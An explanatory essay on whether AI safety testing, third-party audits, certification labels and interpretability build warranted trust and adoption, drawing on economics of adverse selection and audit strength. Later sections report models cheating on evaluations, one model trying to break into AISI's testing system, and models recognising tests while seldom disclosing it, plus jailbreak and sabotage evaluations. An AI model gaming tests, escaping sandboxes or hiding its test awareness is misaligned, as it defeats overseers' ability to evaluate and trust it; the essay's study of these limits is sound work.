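# Do safety evaluations and interpretability build public trust in AI?

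## How safety testing is supposed to lead to trust and use

Companies, governments and independent researchers test AI systems to find out what they can do, how they fail and how people might misuse them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some of the most capable models before release. Other researchers study the computations inside a model to learn why it gives the answers it gives. The usual reason for this work is to prevent harm. Many supporters also argue that it will give people good grounds to trust AI, and that hospitals, banks and government offices will then put AI to good use sooner.

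That argument is a chain of four links:

1. Safety work produces evidence about how an AI system, or the company behind it, behaves.
2. The evidence reaches the people who decide whether to use or permit the system: the public, buyers and regulators.
3. Their trust rises, and it rises for good reason.
4. Beneficial use comes sooner as a result.

Any one of these steps can fail even if the others work. A laboratory can run an excellent test but report the result in a long technical document that no hospital manager reads. Or a manager may read it and be convinced, but not buy the tool because the hospital's insurer refuses to cover it.

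The argument that testing leads to trust and use matters even if AI turns out to be easy to make safe. Tests would then prevent few disasters, which would weaken the usual reason for paying for them, but without them a hospital could not tell a safe system from a dangerous one with good marketing. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, expect people to either blindly accept or wholly reject a perfectly safe system that nobody understands. Rejection can deprive people of a system's benefits even if no accident ever happens. Suppose a diagnostic program would help 10,000 patients a year, and hospitals hold off for three years because they lack proof of safety that a good testing regime could have given them in one. Over the two extra years, 20,000 patients would go without that help. This estimate assumes that the hospitals are waiting for proof.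 If they are waiting for money or new computers, proof would not make them adopt the program sooner.

A lack of evidence about safety can also hurt careful developers in particular. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a careful company spends more on safety, while a careless one can make the same claims for less. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart will not pay extra for care. Economists call this adverse selection, and it can arise even when making AI safe is only somewhat expensive.

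### Four sources of evidence

An **evaluation** is a test that measures what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For example, an evaluator might give a model a thousand medical questions and count the wrong answers. A fixed set of questions with a score is called a benchmark. Like a driving test, an evaluation uses a sample of behavior to infer the rest. Learners drive more carefully with an examiner in the car, and a model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is probably being tested. This recognition is called **evaluation awareness**.

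In a **third-party audit**, an outside body checks a developer's systems, practices and claims, often with access to non-public information. Accountants do this for company finances when they examine bank records that shareholders never see and sign an opinion that shareholders rely on. An AI auditor might read training records, interview staff and check that the company ran the tests it reported. Full audits did not yet exist for the most capable AI systems at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, and most outside evaluators had only the access that any customer has.

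A **certification label** is a short public mark saying that a system has met a standard. A familiar example is the UL mark on phone chargers, from the testing company once known as Underwriters Laboratories. Hardly any shoppers read the test report behind it. Manufacturers pay for such marks when enough buyers avoid goods without them. The mark is useful because it is short, but that also means buyers can't learn from it what the test left out.

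**Mechanistic interpretability** is research that explains why a model behaves as it does by examining the computations inside it. For example, a researcher might look for the internal signal that leads a language model to refuse a request, suppress that signal, and see whether the model still refuses. The aim is a **faithful explanation**, one that reports what actually produced the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as when a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because of low income, but its software based the decision on the applicant's postcode.

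### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trustworthiness, trust and reliance are different things, though everyday speech often treats them as one. If a radiologist uses a program that reads scans, the program's **trustworthiness** is whether it will do what she relies on it to do, such as find tumours. Her **trust** is her willingness to depend on the program even though it could be wrong. Her **reliance** is whether she accepts its reading or checks the scan again herself. She may distrust the program but use it because the hospital requires it, or tell a survey that she trusts it but recheck every scan. So a rise in either reported trust or use does not establish a rise in the other.

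People can also trust a system too much. **Calibrated trust** matches how reliable the system is. Haritz and colleagues call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it undertrust, and note that explaining and promoting an unsafe system produces unjustified confidence. **Warranted trust** must also be caused by the system's actual trustworthiness, and would fall if that trustworthiness were missing. A radiologist who trusts every program she meets, and happens to have a good one, has calibrated trust by luck. Her trust is not warranted, because she would have trusted a bad program just as much. In the chain, trust "for good reason" means warranted trust.

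### Who makes the claim

The idea that good conduct in AI leads to trust, and trust to use, is older than today's chatbots. In December 2018, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) published a draft of its guidelines for trustworthy AI; the final version followed in 2019. AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* said that an ethical approach "will generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake of AI". That sentence does not explain how anyone outside a company would learn that its conduct was good, which tests and audits are meant to show.

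The American version focuses less on ethics and more on predictability. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, and unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence or anywhere else "where lives are at stake". It argues that breakthroughs in interpretability research would let the country use AI more fully in national security. Public opinion plays no part in this reasoning because the government itself is the customer. The plan separately recommends evaluations as a way to measure reliability in regulated industries, and asks regulators to explore using them when applying existing law.

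Elsewhere in the plan, the White House attributes slow adoption of AI in health care and other critical sectors to distrust or poor understanding of the technology, complicated regulation, and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. Better evidence might help with some of these problems but would do little about the others. The White House proposes a "try-first" culture, with regulatory sandboxes where firms deploy AI tools quickly and share the results. This partly reverses the order of the chain, because small-scale use comes first and produces the evidence.

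Brundage and colleagues give the fullest statement, under the heading of "confident investment and deployment". They describe several mechanisms:

- One credible audit can stand in for the separate investigations that many buyers would otherwise have to carry out, which helps most where a buyer has few AI experts.
- The law has not settled what counts as reasonable care in deploying AI, so an adopter who chose an audited system has something to show a court if harm follows.
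- Insurers, some of whom now exclude AI-related harm altogether, would get the standardised data they need to set a price.
- Developers who pass can win contracts on the strength of it, particularly from governments and regulated industries.

This chain depends mostly on procurement officers, lawyers and underwriters, and very little on the general public, so it could hold for them even if ordinary people's opinion of AI didn't change. The reasoning is plausible, and the paper supports it with a precedent. Leaders of the American aviation industry backed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. The paper has no data, however, on whether audits have led anyone to buy AI. Some of its authors also work for organisations that test or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions,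 which would gain business if the proposal succeeded. This doesn't show that they are wrong, but it is a reason to look for independent evidence.

Some buyers say the same. Dave Garland, who runs the investment arm of the US National Association of Realtors, says in Fathom's *The Missing Layer* that the lack of assurance is the biggest barrier to AI adoption in long-established industries. Fathom campaigns for independent verification of AI. However, the same article puts business spending on generative AI at about $37 billion in 2025, more than triple the year before. If uncertainty were stopping businesses from buying AI, their spending would not have grown like that. Both can be true if most of the money is going into low-stakes work while hospitals and lenders hold back from using AI for decisions that could hurt someone, but then the claim applies only to high-stakes uses.

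Testing can also speed adoption without persuading anybody, by preventing accidents. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by AISI and CAISI have found safety problems that developers then fixed. *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the White House plan from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes a warning from Janet Egan that public acceptance of AI is already fragile. She notes that a couple of major incidents undermined decades of progress in nuclear energy. Tests that prevent such an incident in AI protect adoption even if the public never hears of them. If AI is easy to make safe, however, there are few accidents to prevent, and this benefit mostly disappears. The argument that testing speeds adoption then has to rest on evidence that people see and believe.

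### The worry about safety theatre

Critics accept that safety work can make people feel safer, but they doubt that this feeling reflects the actual risk. **Safety theatre** is visible safety activity that reassures people without reducing or revealing risk. **Safety-washing** is presenting a product or company as safer than the evidence supports. Safety theatre can be sincere, as when a diligent team unknowingly runs a test that measures the wrong thing.

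The second term is modeled on "greenwashing". *Safetywashing*, a 2022 forum post, illustrates the parallel with the oil company Chevron, which it says spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. The post concedes that greenwashing often does some real good: hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment a little. An activity can therefore be useful and still mislead, if people overestimate what it achieves. *Beware safety-washing*, from 2023, describes how an AI company might do this, for example by showing off a safety team to the press while giving it little power. It also identifies what may be the worst consequence: a company that can win approval with a label has less reason to do the expensive work the label stands for, so its products may end up less safe than they would have been without the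 label.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) note that scores on popular benchmarks rise closely with model size, which suggests that most benchmarks measure much the same general ability. They ask whether safety benchmarks measure anything more. To the extent that safety benchmarks do not, bigger models will look safer even if nobody has worked on their safety.

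A more recent post, *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* (2026), levels the charge at independent evaluators, naming Apollo Research, METR and AISI. It concludes that outside testing, a flagship project of people who fear AI, has ended up helping the companies that build it. One reader replied that the post overstated its case, but added that even honest, cooperative reporting might leave people less afraid and more complacent about AI. Strictly speaking, this is not theatre, since the reports are accurate, but it becomes a problem if people hear "this model passed these tests" and conclude that AI in general is under control. Financial auditors call a similar problem the "expectations gap", in which the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less.

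These criticisms target the third link, specifically the words "for good reason". Critics can accept that safety activity reaches people, raises their trust and speeds up use, and they fear that it does. So an experiment in which a safety label makes people more willing to use an AI product favours neither side, because both predict that result. They disagree about what happens when the testing behind the label is poor. If trust rises just as much in that case, the result would support the critics.

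Supporters of audits share part of the worry. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could turn into "compliance theater" without public oversight of the auditors, and Garland dismisses as marketing a paid-for badge from a firm that approved a restricted demonstration. How often this happens and whether good design can prevent it are still disputed. The problem is sharper if AI is easy to make safe, because a hollow certificate would then get a safe program into hospitals as quickly as a rigorous one, and for less money. The rigorous one is worth paying for only because nobody knows beforehand which programs are safe, and a certificate that every program can get doesn't help anyone choose between them.

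### What could settle the question

Theory can specify what trust "for good reason" requires, and so what experiments should look for, but it cannot show that anyone has such trust. Research on evaluation and interpretability methods helps show whether they produce sound evidence. If models behave differently when tested, or if explanations of how they work are unfaithful, communicating the results better will only mislead more people.

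Controlled experiments, in which some people see a label or an explanation and others do not, are the best source of evidence on cause and effect. The most informative designs also vary whether the system deserves the label, since only these can separate warranted trust from reassurance. Surveys cover far more people and can measure how much they say they trust AI and what they say would change their minds, but people are not always good judges of what influences them.

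Other industries have used audits and seals for decades, long enough to show what happens when companies pay their own inspectors and when a certified product fails in public. The comparison with AI is loose, because an AI system may change within weeks of certification, while a phone charger stays the same. Researchers can observe all four links together only in AI products already in use, such as medical software and driverless cars. Even there, price, convenience and regulation change at the same time as the safety evidence, so attributing any of the uptake to the evidence requires a careful comparison.

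## When trust in an AI system is warranted

A hospital manager who trusts a scan-reading program may expect it to find most tumours, keep patients' records private, or work as well for women as for men. A program can meet one expectation and fail another. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) calls each expectation a **contract**. On their account, a person trusts a system when she believes it can keep a given contract and accepts that she will be worse off if it does not. Someone who asks a chatbot a question she could easily answer herself runs no risk, so asking her whether she trusts the reply reveals little about trust.

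The choice of contract can matter more than the overall quality of the system. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a program that is right half the time. Suppose it is nearly always right about patients over 60 and nearly always wrong about younger ones. An explanation that reveals this pattern does not improve the program's accuracy, but it gives a doctor good reason to trust the program under a narrower contract that covers only her patients over 60. By the same logic, a certificate that says only "trustworthy AI" does not justify trusting the system for any particular purpose, because nobody can tell which contract the inspectors checked.

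Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, argue that trust is a moral relationship that grows through long dealings with a community, and that engineers cannot build it into a product for auditors to certify. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which relationships make people who they are. They add that people who have lived with surveillance or discrimination may reasonably distrust a system that complies with every formal principle. This seems right about trust but not about trustworthiness, because the number of tumours a program misses does not depend on anyone's relationship with its maker. The criticism has more force against the contract itself, since an audit can show that a system meets the contract's terms but not that the people it affects had any say in them.

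### Trust with the right cause

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a program because its interface looks good. She will often be right, because companies with large budgets can afford both good design and accurate models. But her trust is still unwarranted, because she would trust the program just as much if someone made the model less accurate and left the interface alone.

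The cause of a buyer's trust matters even if that trust is usually correct. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covers 65 papers and finds that researchers often use the various terms for good trust interchangeably. The review separates warranted trust from trust that merely matches a system's trustworthiness. Such matches don't last. Once companies learn that buyers judge a system by its interface, a careless company can hire a designer to make its system look trustworthy.

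Jacovi and colleagues propose a test for warrant with three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for example by handicapping the model or swapping in one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

Trust in an AI system is warranted to the extent that it changes when the system's trustworthiness changes. A survey that measures only how much people trust a system cannot show whether that trust is warranted, regardless of sample size. Even data scientists can develop unwarranted trust, as they did in experiments by Kaur and others, cited by Jacovi and colleagues.

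The test is harder to apply when trust rests on a certificate. If a researcher secretly damages the model, a hospital manager who relies on the certificate will at first trust the model as much as before, because she doesn't know about the change. Whether her trust is warranted then depends on whether the damaged model would lose its certificate, and how soon. If a model changes every month but is inspected only once a year, she may be relying on an inspection of a version that is no longer in use.

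Jacovi and colleagues leave out trust in the developer because they treat it as trust between people, where intentions and bad luck make blame hard to assign and, they say, warrant is ill-defined. This leaves a gap, since audits examine companies as well as models. Their causal idea still seems to apply well enough to companies, because one can ask whether buyers would trust a company less if it stopped running the tests it reports. An auditor who checks whether the company runs those tests gives buyers a way to find out if it has stopped.

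### Reasoning and behaviour as evidence

Trust in an AI system can be warranted by how it reasons. Jacovi and colleagues call this intrinsic trust, and it is the kind that interpretability can support. The user must understand how the system reaches its answers, and that process must match her view of how they should be reached. If she learns that an essay-grading program counts commas, she has reason to distrust it because she knows that commas have little to do with quality. An explanation that misrepresents the process does not warrant trust, however sensible it sounds. Even a faithful explanation may not help if the user doesn't know what good reasoning in the field looks like. Most patients don't know how a radiologist should read a scan, so even a perfect account of how a program reads one would do little to help them judge it.

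Extrinsic trust in an AI system is based on its observed behaviour, much as a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Evaluations supply evidence of that behaviour. Records from real use are the most realistic source, but nobody controls which cases they include. A test set can target one promise, such as equal accuracy for patients of different races, though it may not resemble the cases the system will be used on. People without the skill to judge either kind of evidence can rely on an expert's opinion, but then they also need a reason to trust the expert.

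Jacovi and colleagues describe this as trust in the evaluation scheme. The test data must be accurate and typical of real use, conditions must not shift much afterwards, and the score must measure the promised behaviour itself. The last requirement is hard to meet for a promise such as fairness. Fairness has several mathematical definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them, so a company can pass a fairness test and still be unfair in a sense its customers care about. Ideally, only systems able to keep the contract would pass. No real test is that good, and how much an imperfect one is worth remains an open question.

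### People who did not choose the system

In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) argue that people usually do not choose the AI systems that affect them: "The general public are not users of AI; they are subject to AI." For example, a hospital manager may choose a program that reads scans without her patients having a say, and some of them will never learn that it exists. Standard models of trust describe a person who judges how reliable something is, decides whether to accept the risk, and then acts. Knowles and Richards argue that the public faces obstacles at every stage. People lack the expertise to judge AI systems and often do not notice them, they cannot tell what the risks are, and they have no real opportunity to refuse.

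On this view, people can judge whether someone competent is in charge. Patients who see a white coat in a hospital, for example, assume that the hospital has checked the doctor's diploma and do not inspect it themselves. Knowles and Richards, who draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, conclude that public trust in AI depends on rules, on auditors with the power to enforce them, and on visible penalties for breaking them. They want officials to announce when a harmful system has been found and withdrawn, and they warn against the spread of certificates that companies award themselves. They also expect public explanations of how models work to reduce trust, because such explanations imply that people must check the models themselves. This prediction follows from their theory, and they report no experiment that tests it.

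The objection also weakens the last step of the argument, that trust increases use. If people cannot refuse AI, whether they trust it will not affect how fast it spreads.

Even so, the objection still leaves a role for tests and explanations, and is mainly about who needs the evidence they provide. Knowles and Richards hold that a system should have no part in a decision if nobody can explain it to the relevant experts, and they suggest that auditors could use explanation tools. Interpretability and evaluation would then support public trust indirectly, by giving auditors evidence. If the public trusts an inspectorate that cannot find out whether a lending model discriminates, that trust fails the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose, because the models could get worse without the inspectors or the public noticing.

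It also overstates how little choice people have. Nobody has to open a chatbot account, and citizens can vote against a government that uses an algorithm they dislike, or sue it. To vote or sue on those grounds, they need a different kind of explanation. In *Beyond Transparency*, a study of algorithms in government, Pamuk argues that the usual ways of explaining a system to citizens leave them dependent on experts, and proposes explanations designed for public scrutiny of state power. Knowles and Richards would probably agree with much of this, because they point out that describing how a model works does not reveal who judged it good enough, or why.

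### Well-placed trust and the cost of demanding evidence

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks that raising trust is the wrong goal. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," she says in her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, where she recalls the investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. She wants people to trust the trustworthy and not the rest. By this standard, a safety programme that made the public warier of a bad product would count as a success, even if it slowed sales.

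O'Neill applied the idea to auditors in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), a lecture given after the financial crisis. She argues that an audit should give institutions a reason to behave well and give outsiders evidence they can use, but that it can do the first without the second. Medical consent forms, for example, hold doctors to account but are often too complicated for patients to follow. Simplifying the evidence, however, loses detail. School league tables are easy to read, but they treat top grades in all subjects as equal. O'Neill also observes that polls showed trust falling over the same decades in which accountability grew stricter. That is only a correlation, and she accepts that real malpractice explains part of the decline, but it is a reason to doubt that more auditing will produce more trust by itself.

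In *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that demands for public evidence can damage the work they are meant to check. Non-experts, he notes, cannot follow many of the reasons on which experts act, so experts who must justify themselves to the public come under pressure to find reasons it can follow. They may invent a justification after the fact, which was O'Neill's original worry, or avoid any action they cannot defend in simple terms. At worst, they adopt a simple measure that the public can understand as their own goal.

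Nguyen's examples come from outside AI. Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, long judged them mainly by how little they spent on administration. Donors found this sensible, and charities cut staff until some could no longer work properly. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions, so a country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty looked like a failure. The same could happen in AI. If the public judges developers by one published safety score, the developers' safety teams will have a reason to work on raising the score, even when they judge from experience that the real danger lies elsewhere.

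Nguyen still accepts transparency where the stakes are high or corruption is likely. He discusses COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, as a case where outsiders should see the choices involved. Its developers had to choose between conceptions of fairness, and knowing about machine learning did not make them experts on fairness. But he doubts that expert regulators fully solve the problem, because the public must either trust the regulators or demand that they justify themselves too, which recreates the same dilemma.

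He sees a partial solution in what he calls litmus tests, which are results that non-experts can recognise as success. People can trust bridge-builders because their bridges stay up, and can then extend some trust to the materials scientists whom bridge-builders rely on. Some claims about AI can be checked in this way. If an AI system misses tumours, patients eventually become ill, and a hospital can count the cases. There is no comparable record for checking a claim that a model would never help anyone cause a rare catastrophe, so the public has to take more of that claim on trust.

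In another lecture, which the University of Cambridge has put online, O'Neill says that "where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust". Audits offer neither, so a buyer needs to know how much more she should trust a system that has passed one.

### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can be used to work out when trust is warranted. Suppose a hospital can buy a program for $80,000 that is worth $100,000 to it if the maker's safety claim is sound and nothing otherwise. Buying makes sense only if the chance that the claim is sound exceeds 80%. The hospital starts out believing that 70% of such claims are sound, so it does not buy.

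Now suppose that a strict auditor passes 95% of sound claims and 20% of unsound ones. If a program passes, the chance that its claim is sound is

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20) = 0.665 / 0.725 ≈ 0.92.

The hospital should buy. A lax auditor passes 98% of sound claims but also 90% of unsound ones, and the same calculation gives 0.686 / 0.956, or about 0.72. That is barely higher than where the hospital started, so it should still refuse. For 1,000 programs, of which 700 have sound claims, the results are:

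| | Strict audit | Lax audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sound claims that pass | 665 of 700 | 686 of 700 |
| Unsound claims that pass | 60 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
| Share of passed claims that are unsound | about 8% | about 28% |
| Should the hospital buy? | Yes | No |

The gap between the two pass rates makes a pass informative. This puts the causal idea of Jacovi and colleagues in numerical form. If a sound product became unsound, its chance of passing the strict audit would fall from 95% to 20%, and buyers' trust would usually fall with it. Under the lax audit, its chance would fall only from 98% to 90%, so most of the trust would remain even though the product was no longer sound.

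If people cannot tell strict audits from lax ones, they may buy a product that passed a lax audit as confidently as one that passed a strict audit, even though 28% of the products that pass the lax audit have unsound claims, compared with 8% for the strict audit. At the prices above, hospitals would gain $8.5 million in total if they bought all 725 programs that passed the strict audit, but lose about $7.9 million if they bought all 956 that passed the lax one. Adoption would be higher under the lax audit, so adoption figures alone cannot show that safety work has succeeded.

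More cautious buyers would allow for the chance that a pass came from a lax auditor. If products went to auditors at random, these buyers would keep buying until lax auditors handled slightly more than half of all products. Beyond that point, a pass would no longer raise their confidence above 0.8, so they would reject every product, including those that had passed a strict audit. Lax auditors can therefore lead credulous buyers to accept bad products and cautious buyers to reject good ones.

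The result also depends on buyers' prior beliefs. With these numbers, a strict pass changes the decision of any buyer who initially gives a claim a probability between about 0.46 and 0.8 of being sound. More confident buyers would have bought anyway, and more doubtful ones will still refuse. A lax pass should change the decisions of only the very few buyers who start between about 0.79 and 0.8. Buyers may also be too pessimistic. If 950 of the 1,000 claims were sound but hospitals believed only 70% were, a strict audit would let them buy about 900 sound programs that they would otherwise have turned down.

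### Why careful firms need a credible check

Companies in a real market respond to what buyers do, whereas so far we have assumed that the products on sale stay the same. Suppose a careful company has to charge at least $80,000 to cover its costs, including its safety work, while a careless one can make a similar-looking program for $50,000. Both make the same safety claim. A hospital that thinks 70% of claims are sound will pay either company no more than $70,000. Only the careless company can profit at that price, so careful companies cut their safety work or leave. Once hospitals realise that only careless companies remain, they stop buying, even though they would have paid for a sound program.

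This is the most extreme form of adverse selection, which the economist George Akerlof described as a "market for lemons", after the slang for a bad used car. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) applies his reasoning to AI to argue for independent certification. In the example, a strict audit would fix the market because a hospital would pay up to about $92,000 for a program that had passed, enough to cover the careful company's costs and leave about $12,000 for the audit. Passing a lax audit would raise the price only to $72,000, and careful companies would still lose money.

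Careless companies have good reason to choose the lax auditor. If all the unsound claims in the example went to the lax auditor and all the sound ones to the strict auditor, only 71% of passed claims would be sound, and buyers who saw identical certificates would again be unable to tell sound claims from unsound ones. A label can even attract firms that are worse than the market average. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites Edelman's finding that this happened among websites with a privacy seal. Buyers who know which auditor is lax can prevent this by ignoring its certificates, since companies then have no reason to buy them.

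Credible checks are harder to maintain for AI than for used cars. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), which covers markets where AI agents hire one another, notes that an agent's quality varies from task to task and can change quickly, and that some sellers will learn to look reliable without being so. Such gaming makes unsound claims more likely to pass an audit. In the hospital example, passing the strict audit no longer justifies a purchase once more than about 55% of unsound claims pass, so an audit can become useless to buyers even though it still fails many bad products.

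Companies may also check their AI systems too little even when buyers can recognise good work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that a company that verifies its systems produces tools and knowledge that help everyone else, but bears the whole cost. In its model, companies check less than is best for society whenever the law does not make them pay in full for the harm they cause.

Buyers must also care about the risk. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, value an AI investment as its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty that depends on how much the buyer dislikes risk. A pass on a strict audit raises the expected value of the hospital's program from $70,000 to $92,000 and cuts the standard deviation, which measures how widely outcomes vary, from about $46,000 to $28,000. But Tomei and colleagues suggest that during waves of enthusiasm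 for AI, buyers underestimate both the uncertainty and their own dislike of it. A hospital that shares this enthusiasm may start out believing that 90% of safety claims are sound. It will then buy from the cheapest seller without asking for an audit, and a careful company will earn nothing extra for having passed one.

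## How much tests and audits can show

A passed test should reassure an observer only to the extent that an unsafe product would have failed it. A hospital can estimate this for a scan-reading program by running it on scans with known diagnoses. Nobody can do the same for the worst failures of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems), because those failures are rare or have not happened yet. Observers therefore have to judge what each check would have caught.

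Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could help a novice shut down a power grid. Testers try to get it to do so and fail. If their tests would detect the ability 90% of the time when a model has it, that person's estimate should drop to about 1%. It should drop to about 5% if the tests would detect the ability half the time, and to about 9% if they would detect it 10% of the time. In all three cases, the testers could truthfully report that they found no evidence of the ability.

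### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much they were able to check. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in what the auditor sees and what she takes on the company's word. They also estimate costs, but only roughly.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors assume | What they can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements are true | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
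| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | The samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving them | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, training data and safety decisions | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
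| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; also hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Well-studied cryptography is sound | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Some recent assessments of frontier models already reach AAL-1. A typical conclusion at that level is that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, auditors also rerun some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. They can report that the company ran the tests it described and followed its own rule for releasing the model. These checks catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but neither level is likely to expose fraud.

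So the same audit can be good evidence for one claim and no evidence for another. If an observer suspects that a company is hiding a second, more dangerous model, a pass at AAL-1 should not change her suspicion, because a company with a hidden model would pass just as easily.

The top two levels are meant for people with such suspicions, but they are not yet feasible. An AAL-3 auditor should be able to state that no large undisclosed training run exists. For that she needs a full account of what the company's computers were doing, backed by records that nobody can forge, which is technically hard to produce. Outsiders also need a way to inspect a model without being able to leak it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has tried software for this with AISI, but only on small systems that no customer uses. There is still no agreement on how much a model must change before its certificate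 lapses. The arrangement also requires several auditors to work for years, paid by someone other than the company.

AAL-4 is harder still. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat. Auditors would need chips that can produce proof of what they have run, and would destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Until then, audits can do a good deal to reassure an observer who mainly fears honest mistakes, but little to reassure one who thinks the company is lying.

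### Showing that a model cannot do something

Some difficulties remain even with more access. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one, because a model that fails a task might have completed it if the testers had gone about it differently.

Their example is a test of whether a model can exploit a common type of memory bug. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the bugs. After other researchers gave it better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The higher score doesn't mean GPT-4 Turbo was a dangerous hacker, but the 5% was weak evidence of safety because it mostly measured the testers' setup.

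That model is long out of date, but the logical point still holds, and developers accept it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Mythos 5.1, accepts that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Safeguards against that risk can be justified without an upper bound on the model's abilities. An upper bound is still needed to support Anthropic's view, held "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts required to develop a new weapon.

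Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about deliberate misuse, because testers then have to find only what an attacker could find, not everything the model can do. A company can give testers an advantage over attackers by providing a version without safety training, or by letting them train the model further on the dangerous task. Testers lose that advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Either way, a hostile government may be better than the testers at finding what the model can be made to do.

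Testers can make such results more informative by reporting how much effort an attack took. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described how long the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. Several hours will not stop a determined criminal, but an observer learns far more from that figure than from a statement that the model passed.

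Timing limits tests in two further ways. Companies often plan to test for early warning signs, assuming that weaker abilities appear before dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nothing guarantees this order, or a gap long enough for anyone to notice. They also warn that tests before public release may come too late, because a company's own staff already use the model by then. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a similar case, though one without a catastrophe. Anthropic put an earlier model through a new 24-hour review before wider internal use, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring.

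The 2024 paper's claim that researchers lacked even theoretical approaches to measuring how a model is inclined to use its abilities now looks too strong, because researchers do measure such behaviour, at least in chosen situations. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for sabotage of research by four models and confirmed none. This result is useful but covers only the situations they set up. For *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, UK AISI interviewed 25 experts, who disagreed about whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave provide meaningful evidence. The institute's own view was that current methods largely work on today's systems but depend on features of those systems that are likely to erode.

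Even the lower bounds are less solid than they used to seem, because models sometimes cheat, and a high score shows an ability only if the model actually did the task. UK AISI built a monitor to catch cheating in its own tests and treats the resulting counts as minimums, since the monitor probably misses some cases. In one test, where a setup error had made the task impossible, the model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing system. If the attempt had succeeded, a careless tester might have recorded it as the hacking skill the test was meant to measure.

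### Models that recognise a test

A pass is harder to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness and is now common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

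Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, according to company documents cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Earlier Claude models scored between 32% and 36%. The AISI and Anthropic figures do not conflict, because they measure different things. AISI counted cases where the model considered the possibility that it was being tested. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look at the model's internal state, and counted a case only if a signal of test awareness seemed to affect a concrete choice.

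Testers cannot determine whether a model has recognized a test just by reading what it writes. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

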